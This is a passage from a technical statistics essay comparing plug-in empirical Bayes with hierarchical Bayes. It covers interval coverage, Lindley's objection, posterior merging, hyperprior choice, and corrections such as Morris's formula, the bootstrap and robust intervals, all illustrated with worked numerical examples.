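| Gamma (skewed) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 67% | 75% | 95% |
| Two normal humps | 0.89 | 0.87 | 70% | 79% | 94% |

The two methods' point estimates are about equally accurate, so a forecaster who compared only those would see no reason to prefer either method. But the plug-in intervals are far too narrow. Across all the settings tested, plug-in coverage ranged from 34% to 80%, while hierarchical coverage ranged from 93% to 100%.

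Of the four cases, the two-point case has the worst coverage, even though its true distribution consists of separate points and a discrete estimate is therefore the right kind of prior. If the estimated points are slightly out of place, an interval that shrinks to one of them misses the true value. With a smooth prior, the same displacement would reduce coverage very little. Ignatiadis and Kankanala cite Koenker (2020), who blames discreteness for the low coverage, and add the omitted variance as a further cause. Their simulations do not show how much each contributes, and the two are closely connected, since an average over many discrete priors would be much smoother than any one of them.

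More data improve the intervals only slowly. Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, explains why an unrestricted prior can give good point estimates but poor intervals. Normal noise blurs the fine detail of the true distribution. A posterior mean is a smooth average, so estimating it requires little of that detail, and in Robbins's Poisson problem the forecaster could compute it without estimating the prior at all. The end of an interval is a cut-off with a fixed probability beyond it, and locating it requires the blurred detail.

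In Xie's theory, the error in a posterior mean shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of units. The error in an interval's endpoint shrinks more slowly. Over a class of smooth distributions, its best possible rate is a power of 1/log n, and that power is 3/4 if the density of true values has one well-behaved derivative. Going from a thousand units to a million would then cut the endpoint error by only about 40%, compared with about 97% at a rate of 1/√n. This is a worst-case result, and Kim and Sen prove much faster convergence for a smoothed estimate when the true distribution has a normal component. Still, even thousands of units don't guarantee good intervals if the prior's shape is completely free.

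### Fifteen measures of economic mobility

The best evidence from a realistic setting comes from simulations based on the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from each US census tract fare as adults. Ignatiadis and Kankanala modeled the simulations on fifteen of its outcomes: average income rank, incarceration and reaching the top fifth of incomes, each for five groups defined by race and gender. They kept the real standard errors, drew artificial true values from distributions fitted to the data, and ran each simulation 500 times. Because they knew the true values, they could check whether each interval contained the right one.

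They compared their hierarchical method with a plug-in method called CLOSE, which lets the centre and spread of the prior vary with a tract's standard error. In all fifteen designs the plug-in intervals covered too little, with coverage between 50.2% and 88.6%. The hierarchical intervals covered between 94.5% and 98.4%. These five designs span the range:

| Outcome | Plug-in coverage | Hierarchical coverage | Hierarchical width relative to plug-in |
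|---|---|---|---|
| Income rank, Black children | 88.6% | 95.0% | 1.08 |
| Incarceration, Black children | 87.1% | 96.0% | 1.11 |
| Top fifth of incomes, Black men | 69.9% | 97.0% | 1.19 |
| Incarceration, white children | 61.6% | 97.8% | 1.42 |
| Incarceration, white men | 50.2% | 98.4% | 1.54 |

The two methods' point estimates were again almost equally accurate. A forecaster who knew the true distributions could improve on the raw estimates, and the shares of that improvement that the two methods achieved never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points.

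Narrowness explains only part of the plug-in intervals' poor coverage. If a correctly centred normal interval with 95% coverage became narrower by a factor of 1.54, its coverage would fall to about 80%, not to 50%. Many of the plug-in intervals must therefore have been in the wrong place, which was also the main danger of a wrong τ² for region 1. Coverage was worst for outcomes where the true differences between tracts are small compared with the noise, because the posterior then depends most on the estimated prior. Coverage also tended to be lower for tracts with very small or very large standard errors, where there were few similar tracts for estimating the prior's centre and spread.

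Chen (2026) designed CLOSE for point estimates and did not recommend it for intervals, so the plug-in intervals in this comparison are Ignatiadis and Kankanala's own extension of it. They also built the artificial true values from discrete distributions that vary from one range of standard errors to the next, while both methods assume a single shape, so some of the plug-in's shortfall comes from assuming the wrong shape. The hierarchical method made the same wrong assumption and still covered well, although its coverage of 98.4% for the incarceration of white men suggests that those intervals were wider than necessary.

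Forecasters could easily miss errors like these. If they checked the intervals for incarceration against equally noisy new estimates, the noise would hide most of the problem. But someone who uses the estimates to recommend neighbourhoods to families needs to know about the true values, and overconfidence about them can change the advice.

Ignatiadis and Kankanala give an example from the real data, which cover 10,056 tracts. They estimate the probability that a Black child whose parents were at the 25th percentile of income reaches the top fifth as an adult. For a tract in Englewood, New Jersey, the raw estimate is 9.4%, and the plug-in and hierarchical methods both shrink it to 5.8%. For a tract in Richmond, California, the raw estimate is 14.4%, and the two methods shrink it to 9.8% and 9.3%. The plug-in intervals are 4.9% to 9.2% for Englewood and 9.5% to 10.2% for Richmond, so they do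 not overlap. The hierarchical intervals are wider, at 2.6% to 10.7% and 7.3% to 11.1%, and overlap substantially.

The odds that Richmond's true value is higher than Englewood's are 128 to 1 under the plug-in calculation but 12 to 1 under the hierarchical one. The probability that Englewood is at least as good therefore rises from less than 1% to about 8%. The hierarchical calculation also allows for a link between the two tracts' estimates, which the plug-in calculation treats as independent. Both estimates rely on the same fitted prior, so an error in that prior affects both.

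## When the sample may set the prior

Intervals that are too narrow are a practical problem, and a forecaster can try to widen them. The statistician Dennis Lindley objected to empirical Bayes on principle, and his objection would apply even if the intervals had the right width.

### Lindley's objection

Polson and colleagues recall Lindley's joke that the only person worse than a frequentist is an empirical Bayesian. The argument behind it runs as follows:

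1. A posterior expresses coherent beliefs only if it comes from one joint distribution for the parameters and the data, which the analyst fixed before seeing the data.
2. An estimated prior depends on the data.
3. The plug-in posterior therefore doesn't come from any such joint distribution, and nobody could coherently hold it as a belief.

Lindley is right about the ten regions. A formula that contains an estimate could still happen to match the posterior from a genuine prior, but this one can't. The plug-in posterior gives probability 1 to all ten true deviations being exactly zero when the ten squares sum to 10 or less, and probability 0 when they sum to more. With a genuine prior, the posterior gives ten exact zeros a positive probability whenever the prior does, because normal noise makes any set of measurements possible, and probability 0 whenever the prior does. Whether that probability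 is 0 therefore depends only on the prior, while in the plug-in posterior it depends on the measurements.

Deely and Lindley (1981) recommended hierarchical Bayes instead, under the name "Bayes empirical Bayes".

### Replies from Good, Robbins and practitioners

I. J. Good replies that the plug-in posterior approximates the hierarchical one. He thereby concedes that the hierarchical posterior is the right target, so the argument is then about the size of the approximation error, which we can calculate.

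Robbins's approach rejects the first premise. An empirical Bayes rule is a procedure, and its merit is its average error over many similar cases. Suppose a forecaster applies the same rule δ to n regions whose true deviations are a fixed list of numbers. The average expected squared error is

(1/n) Σ E[(δ(yᵢ) − θᵢ)²]

This is also the expected error for a single region whose true deviation is drawn at random from the list. The best such rule is therefore the Bayes rule whose prior is the list's histogram. Ignatiadis and Kankanala call the equality of these two errors the fundamental theorem of compound decisions. It answers Lindley well, because the histogram is a fact about the regions, not an opinion, so estimating it from measurements is no stranger than estimating a mean.

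But the identity concerns average error, so it does not justify an interval for one region. Robbins also knew that plug-in rules can be improved. In 1951 he considered true values that were each +1 or −1, estimated the share of +1s, and used that share as the prior. He acknowledged that this rule was inadmissible and suggested a full prior as a possible way to do better. Ignatiadis and Kankanala prove that the plug-in rule with the best-fitting prior of any shape is also inadmissible, while their hierarchical posterior mean is admissible. Their simulations suggest that the two methods give nearly the same point estimates.

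Robbins's defence also needs a population of cases. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2026), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, point out that analysts often estimate a prior for the parameters of a single model, where there are no parallel experiments and so no true prior to discover. A VAR has one set of coefficients, and the tightness of its prior does not obviously describe a population, so only Good's reply is available.

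Practitioners usually give a simpler reason, which is that a prior fixed in advance may be badly wrong. Suppose the true τ² is 0.5 and a forecaster shrinks every measurement by a fixed share b. The expected squared error per region is

(1 − b)² + 0.5b²

which is lowest, at 0.33, when b is 2/3. The James–Stein estimate from ten regions has an error of 0.47. A fixed guess does better than that if the guessed τ² is anywhere between 0.04 and 1.7. With 100 regions the James–Stein error falls to 0.35, and only guesses between 0.31 and 0.75 do better. So the practical reply is strong with 100 regions and weak with ten, where even a rough guess beats the estimate. It also doesn't quite meet Lindley's point, because he recommended a hyperprior and not a fixed guess.

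### The 2026 dispute over David Blei's programme

Polson and colleagues revived Lindley's objection in May 2026, ahead of a lecture that David Blei, a statistician and computer scientist at Columbia University, was due to give that August. Blei (2026) wrote in *A Fresh Look at Empirical Bayes* that the lecture would cover priors derived from symmetries, models that exist only as simulators, and combining experiments with observational studies.

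The work on symmetry starts from a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the regions carries no information, and the list of regions could be extended indefinitely, then the true deviations behave like independent draws from some unknown distribution g. A full Bayesian would also give g a distribution. Wu, Weinstein and Blei (2025), in *Bayesian Empirical Bayes*, extend the idea to tables, where the order of rows and columns doesn't matter, and to maps, where a shift in location doesn't matter. They acknowledge replacing the distribution over g with a single estimate. They argue that the data come from one g, so with enough data a posterior for g should concentrate on it, and that averaging over every possible g is often too hard to compute. They present their method as a continuation of Deely and Lindley's, since both treat the unknown prior as something to infer.

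Polson and colleagues answer that Deely and Lindley averaged over the unknown prior, while Blei's group maximizes. They add that a theorem about the form of g provides neither an estimate of g nor a measure of its uncertainty. Blei's large-sample argument holds only when there are enough data to determine g, and Wu, Weinstein and Blei list consistency and the amount of data required among the open questions. Their main simulations also test point estimates, not intervals. On noisy matrices, their method had the lowest error of three empirical Bayes methods in 50 of 60 settings. This is good evidence that the method works for denoising, but it doesn't address the objection about uncertainty.

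Polson and colleagues are less convincing when they say that a proper hyperprior adds negligible computation. Even with the plug-in, a single fit to a table of 226 genes and 251 patients took Blei's group about five minutes on a fast graphics processor. Averaging over g would presumably take longer. Polson and colleagues also acknowledge that simulation for the horseshoe, the prior they favour, can be slow to explore the posterior in high dimensions.

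Some of Blei's work has a different aim from Lindley's. Kucukelbir and Blei (2014), in *Population Empirical Bayes*, want accurate predictions from a model that is wrong. Their simplest procedure is this:

1. Draw many new datasets from the original one, with replacement.
2. Compute a posterior from each.
3. Score how well each posterior predicts the original data.
4. Forecast from the posterior with the best score.

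In their example, waiting times usually have a Poisson distribution with rate 5, but 5% of the time a network failure raises the rate to 50. The model allows only one rate, so ordinary Bayes settles near the overall mean of 7.25, which describes neither state, while the new method settles near 5.

Polson and colleagues object that the resampled datasets are fictitious and that the prior again comes from the data. I think this matters less when a method's designers judge it by how well it predicts held-out data, which is a fair test. A bigger problem for a forecaster is that a forecast near 5 barely reflects the failures, which produce one observation in twenty.

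Polson and colleagues also object to the name "population posterior" and would change it, though they accept the distribution as a target for prediction. Blei and co-authors introduced the term in 2015 for the average of the posteriors that repeated samples from the population would give. The preview of the simulator work treats this average as one form of the best empirical Bayes prior. For n measurements of one region under a flat prior, each posterior is N(ȳ, 1/n), and ȳ varies around the true deviation θ with variance 1/n. The average is therefore N(θ, 2/n), which has twice the variance of an actual posterior.

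### An estimated bias that makes an experiment look better

*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026), from Blei's own group, gives the strongest warning against setting a prior from the same sample. The paper considers one randomized experiment and many observational studies of the same effect. The experiment is unbiased but noisy. Each observational study has its own bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance γ².

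Suppose the experiment has variance 1, and each of twenty observational studies has variance 2 once the spread of biases is included. An analyst who estimates μ from these same studies gets the average observational result minus the experimental result. Subtracting this bias makes the observational studies agree, on average, exactly with the experiment. They cannot move the estimate of the effect at all. But the plug-in formula still counts them as evidence, and gives a posterior variance of

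1/(1 + 20/2) = 0.09

The reported standard deviation is 0.30 when it should be 1, so a 95% interval contains the true effect only about 45% of the time. This is double counting, because the analyst forces the studies to agree with the experiment and then treats the agreement as confirmation. Adding more studies makes the error worse. A flat hyperprior on μ would leave the variance at 1, because observational results depend only on the sum of the effect and the mean bias, so no number of studies can separate the two.

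The group tested this on data from a field experiment in Atlanta that sent households messages about their water use. They kept 1% of the data as a small experiment and turned the rest into artificially biased studies.

| Method | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full experiment | −0.48 | −0.86 to −0.10 |
| Small experiment alone | −1.40 | −4.89 to 2.08 |
| Bias estimated from the same studies | −1.40 | −1.84 to −0.97 |
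| Bias estimated from calibration studies | −0.58 | −0.90 to −0.27 |

The calibration studies in the last row measure things whose true effect is zero by design, so any effect they find is bias. This solves the problem if their biases come from the same distribution, but Polson and colleagues note that this assumption may not hold outside a single database.

Polson and colleagues also point out that the calibrated method still treats the estimates of μ and γ² as known, which can make it greatly understate the error. With the variances above, 1,000 observational studies and ten calibration studies, the method would give a standard deviation of 0.04 for an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Wu, Salazar and colleagues' theorem that the error vanishes assumes that the numbers of observational and calibration studies both grow.

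### When two posteriors merge

If Good is right, the plug-in posterior should come to agree with a genuine Bayesian posterior as data accumulate. Two posteriors merge if the difference between them shrinks to zero as the sample grows. They merge weakly if, for every bounded continuous function of the parameters, the difference between its averages under the two posteriors shrinks to zero. They merge strongly if the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event shrinks to zero. A posterior that puts all its probability on 0 and the posterior N(0, 1/n) merge weakly, since both concentrate at 0. They don't merge strongly, because the event that the parameter is exactly 0 has probability 1 under the first and probability 0 under the second for every n.

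Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012) prove in *Bayes and empirical Bayes* that the plug-in posterior merges weakly with every genuine posterior if and only if it is consistent, meaning that it concentrates at the true value, whatever that value is. Consistency requires stronger conditions for an estimated prior than for a fixed one, and they give a counterexample.

If no choice of hyperparameter can make the prior density infinite at the true parameter value, then under regularity conditions the posteriors merge strongly, and the estimated hyperparameter converges to its "oracle" value, the one that gives the true parameter the highest prior density. If some choice can make the density infinite there, strong merging can fail.

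A single region, with n measurements averaging ȳ and a prior N(0, τ²) on its true deviation, shows both cases. The maximum-likelihood estimate of τ² is ȳ² − 1/n, or zero if that is negative. If the true deviation is 2, the estimate approaches 4, and N(0, 4) has the highest density at 2 of all these priors. If the true deviation is 0, the prior density there grows without limit as τ² shrinks. The estimate is then exactly zero whenever ȳ lies within one standard error of 0, which happens in 68% of samples however large n is. In those samples the plug-in forecaster is certain that the deviation is zero, while a forecaster with any fixed positive τ² has a posterior close to N(ȳ, 1/n), and the two posteriors do not converge as n grows.

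Where merging holds, it holds for every smooth prior, so it gives no reason to prefer an estimated one. Rizzelli and colleagues therefore compare how fast the differences vanish. The gap between the plug-in posterior and a posterior with some other fixed hyperparameter generally shrinks like 1/√n, and the gap between their forecasts shrinks like 1/n. The corresponding gaps between the plug-in and oracle versions shrink faster.

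For a region with a true deviation of 2 and 100 measurements, their formula implies that the probability of an event can differ by up to 6 percentage points between the plug-in posterior and the posterior with τ² = 1. Forecasts of the next measurement from these two posteriors differ by at most about 0.6 points. The plug-in and oracle posteriors typically differ by only about 0.2 points.

This only partly supports Good, because the plug-in forecaster ends up close to someone who happened to choose the best prior in the family, not to someone who averaged over a hyperprior. Rizzelli and colleagues say they are not recommending empirical Bayes over the hierarchical approach, which uses a different prior and can express more structured information.

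Merging also depends on how the parameters share hyperparameters. If each regression coefficient has its own prior variance, any coefficient that is truly zero has the same problem as the single region above, and merging fails. Rizzelli and colleagues also simulated a regression with fifteen coefficients, eleven of them zero, whose Laplace priors (sharply peaked at zero) all shared one hyperparameter. Its oracle value was 2.31, and they estimated it at 2.50 from 40 observations and 2.29 from 300. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the plug-in and oracle posteriors merge at the faster rate in this shared case.

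Convergence can also be extremely slow. In one example, a model with ten groups was fitted to 400 observations that came from two groups. One hyperparameter controls the expected number of groups under the prior, and its ideal value was about 0.02. Maximum likelihood gave 0.63, which is better than the common default of 1 but still far too high. The proven convergence rate for this estimate is log log n/log n, which falls only from 0.30 at 400 observations to 0.19 at a million.

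These theorems mostly concern growing information about a fixed set of parameters. A statistical office with one measurement per region can get more data only by adding regions, so the prior still matters for each region, no matter how many there are. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo leave that case out, calling it a more standard comparison.

### Choosing predictors

Rognon-Vael and Rossell warn that a forecaster who estimates one prior probability for all candidate predictors in a regression can get an estimate of exactly 0 or 1. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo credit Scott and Berger (2010) with showing this.

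This happens because the marginal likelihood of p is a weighted average of the marginal likelihoods of all possible sets of predictors. At p = 0, all the weight is on the empty set. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so if the empty set has the highest marginal likelihood, the estimate of p is 0.

The estimate can be 0 even when one predictor has good evidence behind it. A predictor's Bayes factor, written BFⱼ for predictor j, is how many times more probable the data are with it than without it. If the predictors are uncorrelated and the noise variance is known, the marginal likelihood of p is proportional to the product of

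1 − p + p × BFⱼ

over all predictors. Suppose one of ten predictors has a Bayes factor of 8 and the other nine have 0.2. The slope of the log marginal likelihood at p = 0 is the sum of BFⱼ − 1, which is 7 − 7.2 = −0.2. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so its peak is at p = 0. The plug-in forecaster excludes the promising predictor with complete certainty, despite evidence of 8 to 1 in its favour. With a flat hyperprior on p, its probability of belonging is 51%.

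More observations do not remove the uncertainty about p, because ten predictors provide at most ten trials for estimating it, however precisely the data measure each one. Suppose there are enough observations to establish that none of the ten belongs in the model. The estimate of p is then 0, so the plug-in forecaster would give an eleventh candidate no chance of belonging. The hierarchical forecaster with a flat hyperprior has seen ten failures in ten trials and would give it a probability of 1/12.

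Scott and Berger also proved that a serious difference between the two approaches can remain when the estimate of p converges to the true value. For example, if 10 of 100 candidate predictors belong in the model, fixing p at 0.1 gives the correct set 13 times the prior probability that a flat hyperprior gives it. If 1,000 of 10,000 belong, the ratio is 133. The two approaches may still agree closely on any single predictor.

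### A hundred regions

Now suppose the office measures 100 regions and the squares sum to 150. The average square is still 1.5, so the estimate of τ² is still 0.5 and the plug-in forecast for a region measured at 3 is still 1.00 ± 2.26. But the marginal likelihood is now proportional to B⁵⁰ exp(−75B), which has a much sharper peak. With B uniform between 0 and 1 as before, its posterior has mean 0.680 and variance 0.0089. For a region at 3,

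posterior variance = 0.320 + 9 × 0.0089 = 0.40

| | 10 regions | 100 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood at τ² = 0, relative to peak | 62% | 0.9% |
| 95% likelihood range for τ² | 0 to 3.2 | 0.15 to 1.0 |
| Hierarchical SD, true deviation (plug-in 0.58) | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Hierarchical SD, next measurement (plug-in 1.15) | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| Hierarchical mean, uniform hyperprior on B | 1.03 | 0.96 |
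| Hierarchical mean, flat hyperprior on τ² | 1.5 | 1.04 |

The plug-in standard deviation is now 9% too small for the true deviation and about 2% too small for the next measurement, compared with 30% and 11% before. The choice of hyperprior also matters much less, so forecasters with quite different hyperpriors would reach conclusions close to the plug-in result. If the true τ² is 0.5, the chance of estimating it as zero falls from 24% to 0.4%.

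We can work out roughly how many regions are enough. With k regions, the second derivative of the log marginal likelihood with respect to B is −k/(2B²), so the variance of B is about 2B²/k when the peak is sharp. The omitted variance for a region measured at y₁ is then

2B²y₁²/k

which is 8/k for B = 2/3 and y₁ = 3. Keeping the plug-in standard deviation within 5% of the hierarchical one takes about 220 regions for the true deviation and about 55 for the next measurement. A region measured at 6 needs four times as many. These figures assume that the true deviations really have a normal distribution.

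Many real applications are smaller than this. Ignatiadis and Kankanala list recent economic studies of 68 policies, 75 nurse practitioners and 108 firms.

### Conditions for using the sample

The number of regions is a useful guide only if the regions are exchangeable, meaning that nothing we know besides the measurements distinguishes one from another, and if there are many regions relative to the number of hyperparameters. Wu, Weinstein and Blei illustrate this with a flexible prior that uses information about the rows and columns of a table and a simpler one that ignores it. In one of their simulations, on 20 by 20 tables, the flexible prior left 35% of the raw squared error and the simpler one left 17%. On 100 by 100 tables, the flexible prior did better, leaving 10% compared with 13%.

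A forecaster should also look at the whole marginal likelihood curve, not just its peak. If the curve is still high at a boundary, such as τ² = 0 or p = 0, the plug-in estimate can turn weak evidence into certainty. The sample fails this check with 10 regions but passes with 100.

A sharp peak isn't enough if a change in the hyperparameter can offset a change in the target of the forecast. The mean bias of the observational studies had a good estimate, and more studies made it look more reliable, but every error in the experiment passed directly into that estimate. If a different value of the target would have produced a different estimate of the hyperparameter, a hierarchical calculation or separate data is safer. In the regional example, this dependence is weak when there are many regions, because each one contributes little to the estimate of τ².

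Drug safety meets most of these conditions. DuMouchel (1999) modelled adverse event counts for thousands of drug-event combinations with only five hyperparameters. According to Polson and colleagues, full hierarchical calculations give nearly identical answers in this case because the marginal likelihood is so sharply peaked. They still consider the plug-in unnecessary with modern computing, but it does little damage here.

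Whether a plug-in prior is suitable also depends on the purpose of the forecast. It can be acceptable for finding the best single figure for each of many regions but unsuitable for estimating the chance of an extreme outcome. According to Ignatiadis and Kankanala, Liu, Moon and Schorfheide used empirical Bayes in 2020 to forecast many short series together, then adopted a fully Bayesian approach, which they considered preferable for interval and density forecasts because it includes all the sources of uncertainty.

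### Mild uses of the sample

Adding a hyperprior doesn't fully satisfy Lindley's first premise if the analyst looks at the data to choose it. Rizzelli and colleagues observe that hyperpriors usually have their own settings, and that analysts can be tempted to take those from the data too. Some software for mixture models allows data-based settings, to make the prior as vague as possible.

The effect can be very small. Suppose the office doesn't know the norm and has to estimate the mean of the k regions. It gives this mean a normal hyperprior centred on the sample average, with a variance nine times the sample variance s². Any prior centred on the sample acts as extra data, but this one adds only as much as one ninth of a region would. It makes the standard deviation of the mean about 0.6% too small with ten regions and about 0.06% too small with 100.

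Setting the range of a hyperprior from the sample is similar. If the forecaster of the ten regions makes τ² uniform between 0 and 150, a hundred times the average square, the upper limit has practically no effect, because the marginal likelihood is already negligible well below 150. If the upper limit is the average square itself, 1.5, the hyperprior excludes values of τ² that would otherwise have 37% of the posterior probability. A scale taken from the data is harmless when doubling or halving it leaves the forecast almost unchanged, which the forecaster can check by rerunning the model.

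## Ways to restore the missing uncertainty

A plug-in forecaster understates the uncertainty by fixing τ² at one value, so the most direct remedy is to let τ² take a range of values. The forecaster can also keep the plug-in estimate and widen the intervals, or use different data to set the prior. No single remedy corrects every fault described so far, so the choice depends on which fault the forecast has.

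### Sampling the hyperparameters

Karlsson's recipe for simulating a forecast began with a draw of θ from its posterior. A hierarchical forecaster draws the hyperparameters first. Giannone and colleagues do this for VARs with a Metropolis algorithm, a simple kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. Find the peak of the hyperparameters' posterior, p(γ | y), and start there.
2. Propose a new value, γ*, from a normal distribution centred on the current one.
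3. Divide p(γ* | y) by p(γ | y). If the ratio is at least 1, move to γ*. If not, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay put.
4. Draw the VAR's coefficients and shock variances from their posterior given the current γ.
5. Draw a future path of the series using those values, and keep it.
6. Return to step 2.

Step 3 uses only the marginal likelihood times the hyperprior, because the unknown constant cancels in the ratio. For the ten regions with a flat hyperprior on τ², the marginal likelihood at τ² = 4 is 8% of its value at 0.5. The sampler therefore accepts 8% of proposed moves from 0.5 to 4 and all proposed moves from 4 to 0.5. It always rejects negative proposals, because the hyperprior is zero for negative values.

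This rule visits each value in the right proportion. Suppose the chain is at a and b with frequencies proportional to p(a) and p(b). Moves from a to b then occur in proportion to

p(a) × min(1, p(b)/p(a)) = min(p(a), p(b))

which is also the rate of moves from b to a. The two flows cancel, so the frequencies stay as they are. The size of the proposed steps affects only the speed. Tiny steps explore slowly and huge ones nearly always fail, so Giannone and colleagues scale them until about 20% succeed.

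Neighbouring paths often share the same γ because the sampler rejects most proposals, but over a long run the paths come from many values of γ, so the collection includes the uncertainty that the plug-in omits. Earlier work used the sample to fix the scales of the Minnesota prior. Giannone and colleagues treat these scales as hyperparameters too, so their sampler also removes that use of the data. It needs little computation because a VAR's marginal likelihood has a closed form and there are few hyperparameters (three, plus one for each series). In models without a closed form, the forecaster usually has to sample γ and θ together, which can be much slower.

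### Hyperpriors that cause trouble

The sampler still needs a hyperprior, and with ten regions the choice affects the forecasts. The forecast for region 1 is 1.0 with a hyperprior flat in B, 1.1 with one flat in τ, and 1.5 with one flat in τ². A hyperprior flat in log τ² gives an improper posterior.

A forecaster may not notice the last problem, since putting a floor under τ² makes the posterior proper again. But the forecast then depends on the floor. For region 1, it is about 0.7 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.3 with a floor of one millionth, and it goes to 0 as the floor does. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, finds the same weakness in a popular default, the inverse-gamma prior with both parameters close to zero. He explains that the data can never rule out a between-group variance of zero, so the hyperprior must not put infinite weight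 there.

Very large values of τ² can also cause trouble. As τ² grows, the marginal likelihood for k regions falls like (τ²)^(−k/2), so under a hyperprior flat in τ² its integral is finite only if k is at least three. If the forecaster also has to estimate the norm, the minimum rises to four. Gelman advises against this hyperprior and usually prefers one that is flat in τ, which needs at least three regions when the norm is unknown.

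With few groups, he recommends a proper hyperprior with a gentle slope, such as the half-Cauchy distribution. Its scale can be based on knowledge of the problem. In his example, eight schools run coaching programmes for a test scored from 200 to 800, and he takes 100 points as a realistic upper limit for the standard deviation between schools. That limit comes from how the test works, so using it to set the scale doesn't count the eight results twice.

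Giannone and colleagues also use proper hyperpriors. In their larger models, the marginal likelihood was sometimes nearly flat in one of the hyperparameters, and a proper hyperprior kept the results stable. They report that their findings also held with completely flat hyperpriors.

### Correcting the plug-in interval

Before simulation was cheap, statisticians looked for a formula that would add the missing variance. The correction by Morris, as Armstrong and colleagues give it, uses the James–Stein estimate of B and adds

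2B̂²y₁²/(k − 2)

to the plug-in variance. It is easy to see where this comes from. Under a hyperprior flat in τ², the posterior for B is proportional to B^(k/2 − 2) exp(−SB/2), where S is the sum of squares. Ignoring the limit B ≤ 1, this is a gamma distribution with mean (k − 2)/S, which is the James–Stein estimate B̂, and variance 2B̂²/(k − 2). Multiplying that variance by y₁² gives Morris's term. So the correction is hierarchical Bayes with one approximation. (The intervals that Morris proposed in 1977 also came from an uninformative prior.)

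For region 1 the approximation is rough. It adds 0.64 to the variance of the true deviation, raising it from 0.47 to 1.11. The variance under a flat prior is 1, so the corrected interval is wider than one without shrinkage. The exact calculation, which keeps B within its limit, gives a variance of 0.91.

Laird and Louis's bootstrap replaces the formula with simulated samples:

1. Estimate τ² from the real measurements.
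2. Draw ten true deviations from N(0, τ̂²), and add noise to get ten artificial measurements.
3. Estimate τ² again, from the artificial measurements.
4. Use this new estimate to compute the plug-in posterior for region 1's real measurement.
5. Repeat many times and average the posteriors.

The bootstrap averages the posteriors over the estimates of τ² that might have arisen if the true value were τ̂². A hierarchical forecaster averages the same posteriors over the values of τ² that are plausible given the data.

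| Method | Forecast mean | SD, true deviation | SD, next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, maximum likelihood | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Plug-in, James–Stein | 1.40 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| Morris's correction | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| Bootstrap, maximum likelihood | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.32 |
| Hierarchical, flat in B | 1.03 | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| Hierarchical, flat in τ² | 1.52 | 0.95 | 1.38 |

The bootstrap gets the spread about right but moves the centre down. Maximum likelihood overestimates B on average, and estimating B again from artificial data adds the same bias a second time. The bootstrap also depends on a reasonable first estimate. If region 1's measurement had been 1.9 and the estimate of τ² were zero, the artificial regions would not differ. Some artificial samples would still give a positive estimate by chance, so the standard deviation would be 0.45, above the plug-in's zero but below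 the hierarchical figure of 0.60.

Carlin and Gelfand's approach keeps the plug-in posterior but changes the nominal level of the interval. The forecaster simulates artificial regions as before and counts how often the plug-in intervals contain those regions' true deviations. If nominal 99% intervals contain them 95% of the time, the forecaster computes a 99% interval from the real data and reports it as a 95% interval.

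With ten regions and a true τ² of 0.5, maximum likelihood estimates τ² as zero in about 24% of samples. The interval then has zero width at every nominal level, so raising the level can't bring coverage above about 76%. Recalibration therefore needs an estimate that stays above zero, such as Morris's version, which keeps B at or below 0.8 here.

Armstrong and colleagues say they know of no formal result that justifies either Morris's adjustment or a bootstrap adjustment in their setting. For small-area estimates, *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025) shows that a corrected interval has close to the stated posterior probability under a particular hyperprior. A Bayesian can therefore use the formula as a shortcut and avoid simulations that vary from run to run. But the matching hyperprior depends on each area's own noise variance. If the variances differ,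 the intervals for different areas correspond to different hyperpriors, and Lindley would presumably object that no single set of beliefs produces them all.

### Guarding against a wrong prior shape

All of these corrections assume that the true deviations have a normal distribution. Armstrong and colleagues drop that assumption. They centre the interval on the usual shrunken estimate and make it wide enough for any distribution of the true deviations with the same variance.

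Given the true deviation θ, the estimate (1 − B)y has a standard error of 1 − B and a bias of −Bθ. Dividing the bias by the standard error gives

b = −θ/τ²

because B/(1 − B) = 1/τ². An interval that extends χ standard errors either side of the estimate misses θ with probability

Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Nobody knows the distribution of b, but the average of b² must be 1/τ². The method searches all distributions that satisfy this condition for the one with the highest average probability of a miss, then sets χ so that this worst case is 5%.

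With τ² = 0.5, χ is about 4.8 and the interval for region 1's true deviation is 1.00 ± 1.61, compared with 1.00 ± 1.13 under the normal prior. In the worst case, about 94% of regions have a true deviation of exactly 0, and the other 6% are 2.8 above or below the norm. The wider interval almost never misses the true deviation in the first group but misses it in about 80% of the second, for an overall miss rate of 5%.

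Average coverage means that at least 95% of the intervals, across all regions, should contain their true values. As this worst case shows, the misses can fall mostly on the few regions that really differ. Region 1 could well be one of them, since its interval ends at 2.6. Xie similarly describes this coverage as a population average, which concerns the uncertainty before any data arrive.

Armstrong and colleagues defend average coverage by arguing that shrinkage itself accepts worse results for some units in return for better results on average. The units whose intervals cover too little are nearly the same ones for which the shrunken estimate is less accurate than the raw one. They also cite a result of Pratt (1961), which implies that 95% intervals with guaranteed coverage for each unit could be at most 15% shorter than the unshrunken ones. This defence is fair for someone who publishes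 hundreds of estimates, but much weaker for someone who cares about one unusual region. For that case, they offer a version with the stated coverage among units whose measurements fall in a chosen range, but it needs many units to estimate the density of the measurements in that range.

The extra width needed for protection falls if the forecaster also limits the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance. The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and about 16 in the worst case above. If the distribution is normal and B is at most 0.9, the interval that uses both limits is no more than 11.4% wider than the normal-prior interval.

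The data do not always help in this way. Armstrong and colleagues applied their method to 595 US commuting zones, estimating how an extra year of childhood in each one changes a child's later income rank. The estimated kurtosis was so large that limiting it had no effect. For children of parents at the 25th percentile, the robust 90% intervals were on average 58% wider than the normal-prior intervals, but still only a quarter as wide as the unshrunken ones, at about ±$160 of annual income instead of ±$643.

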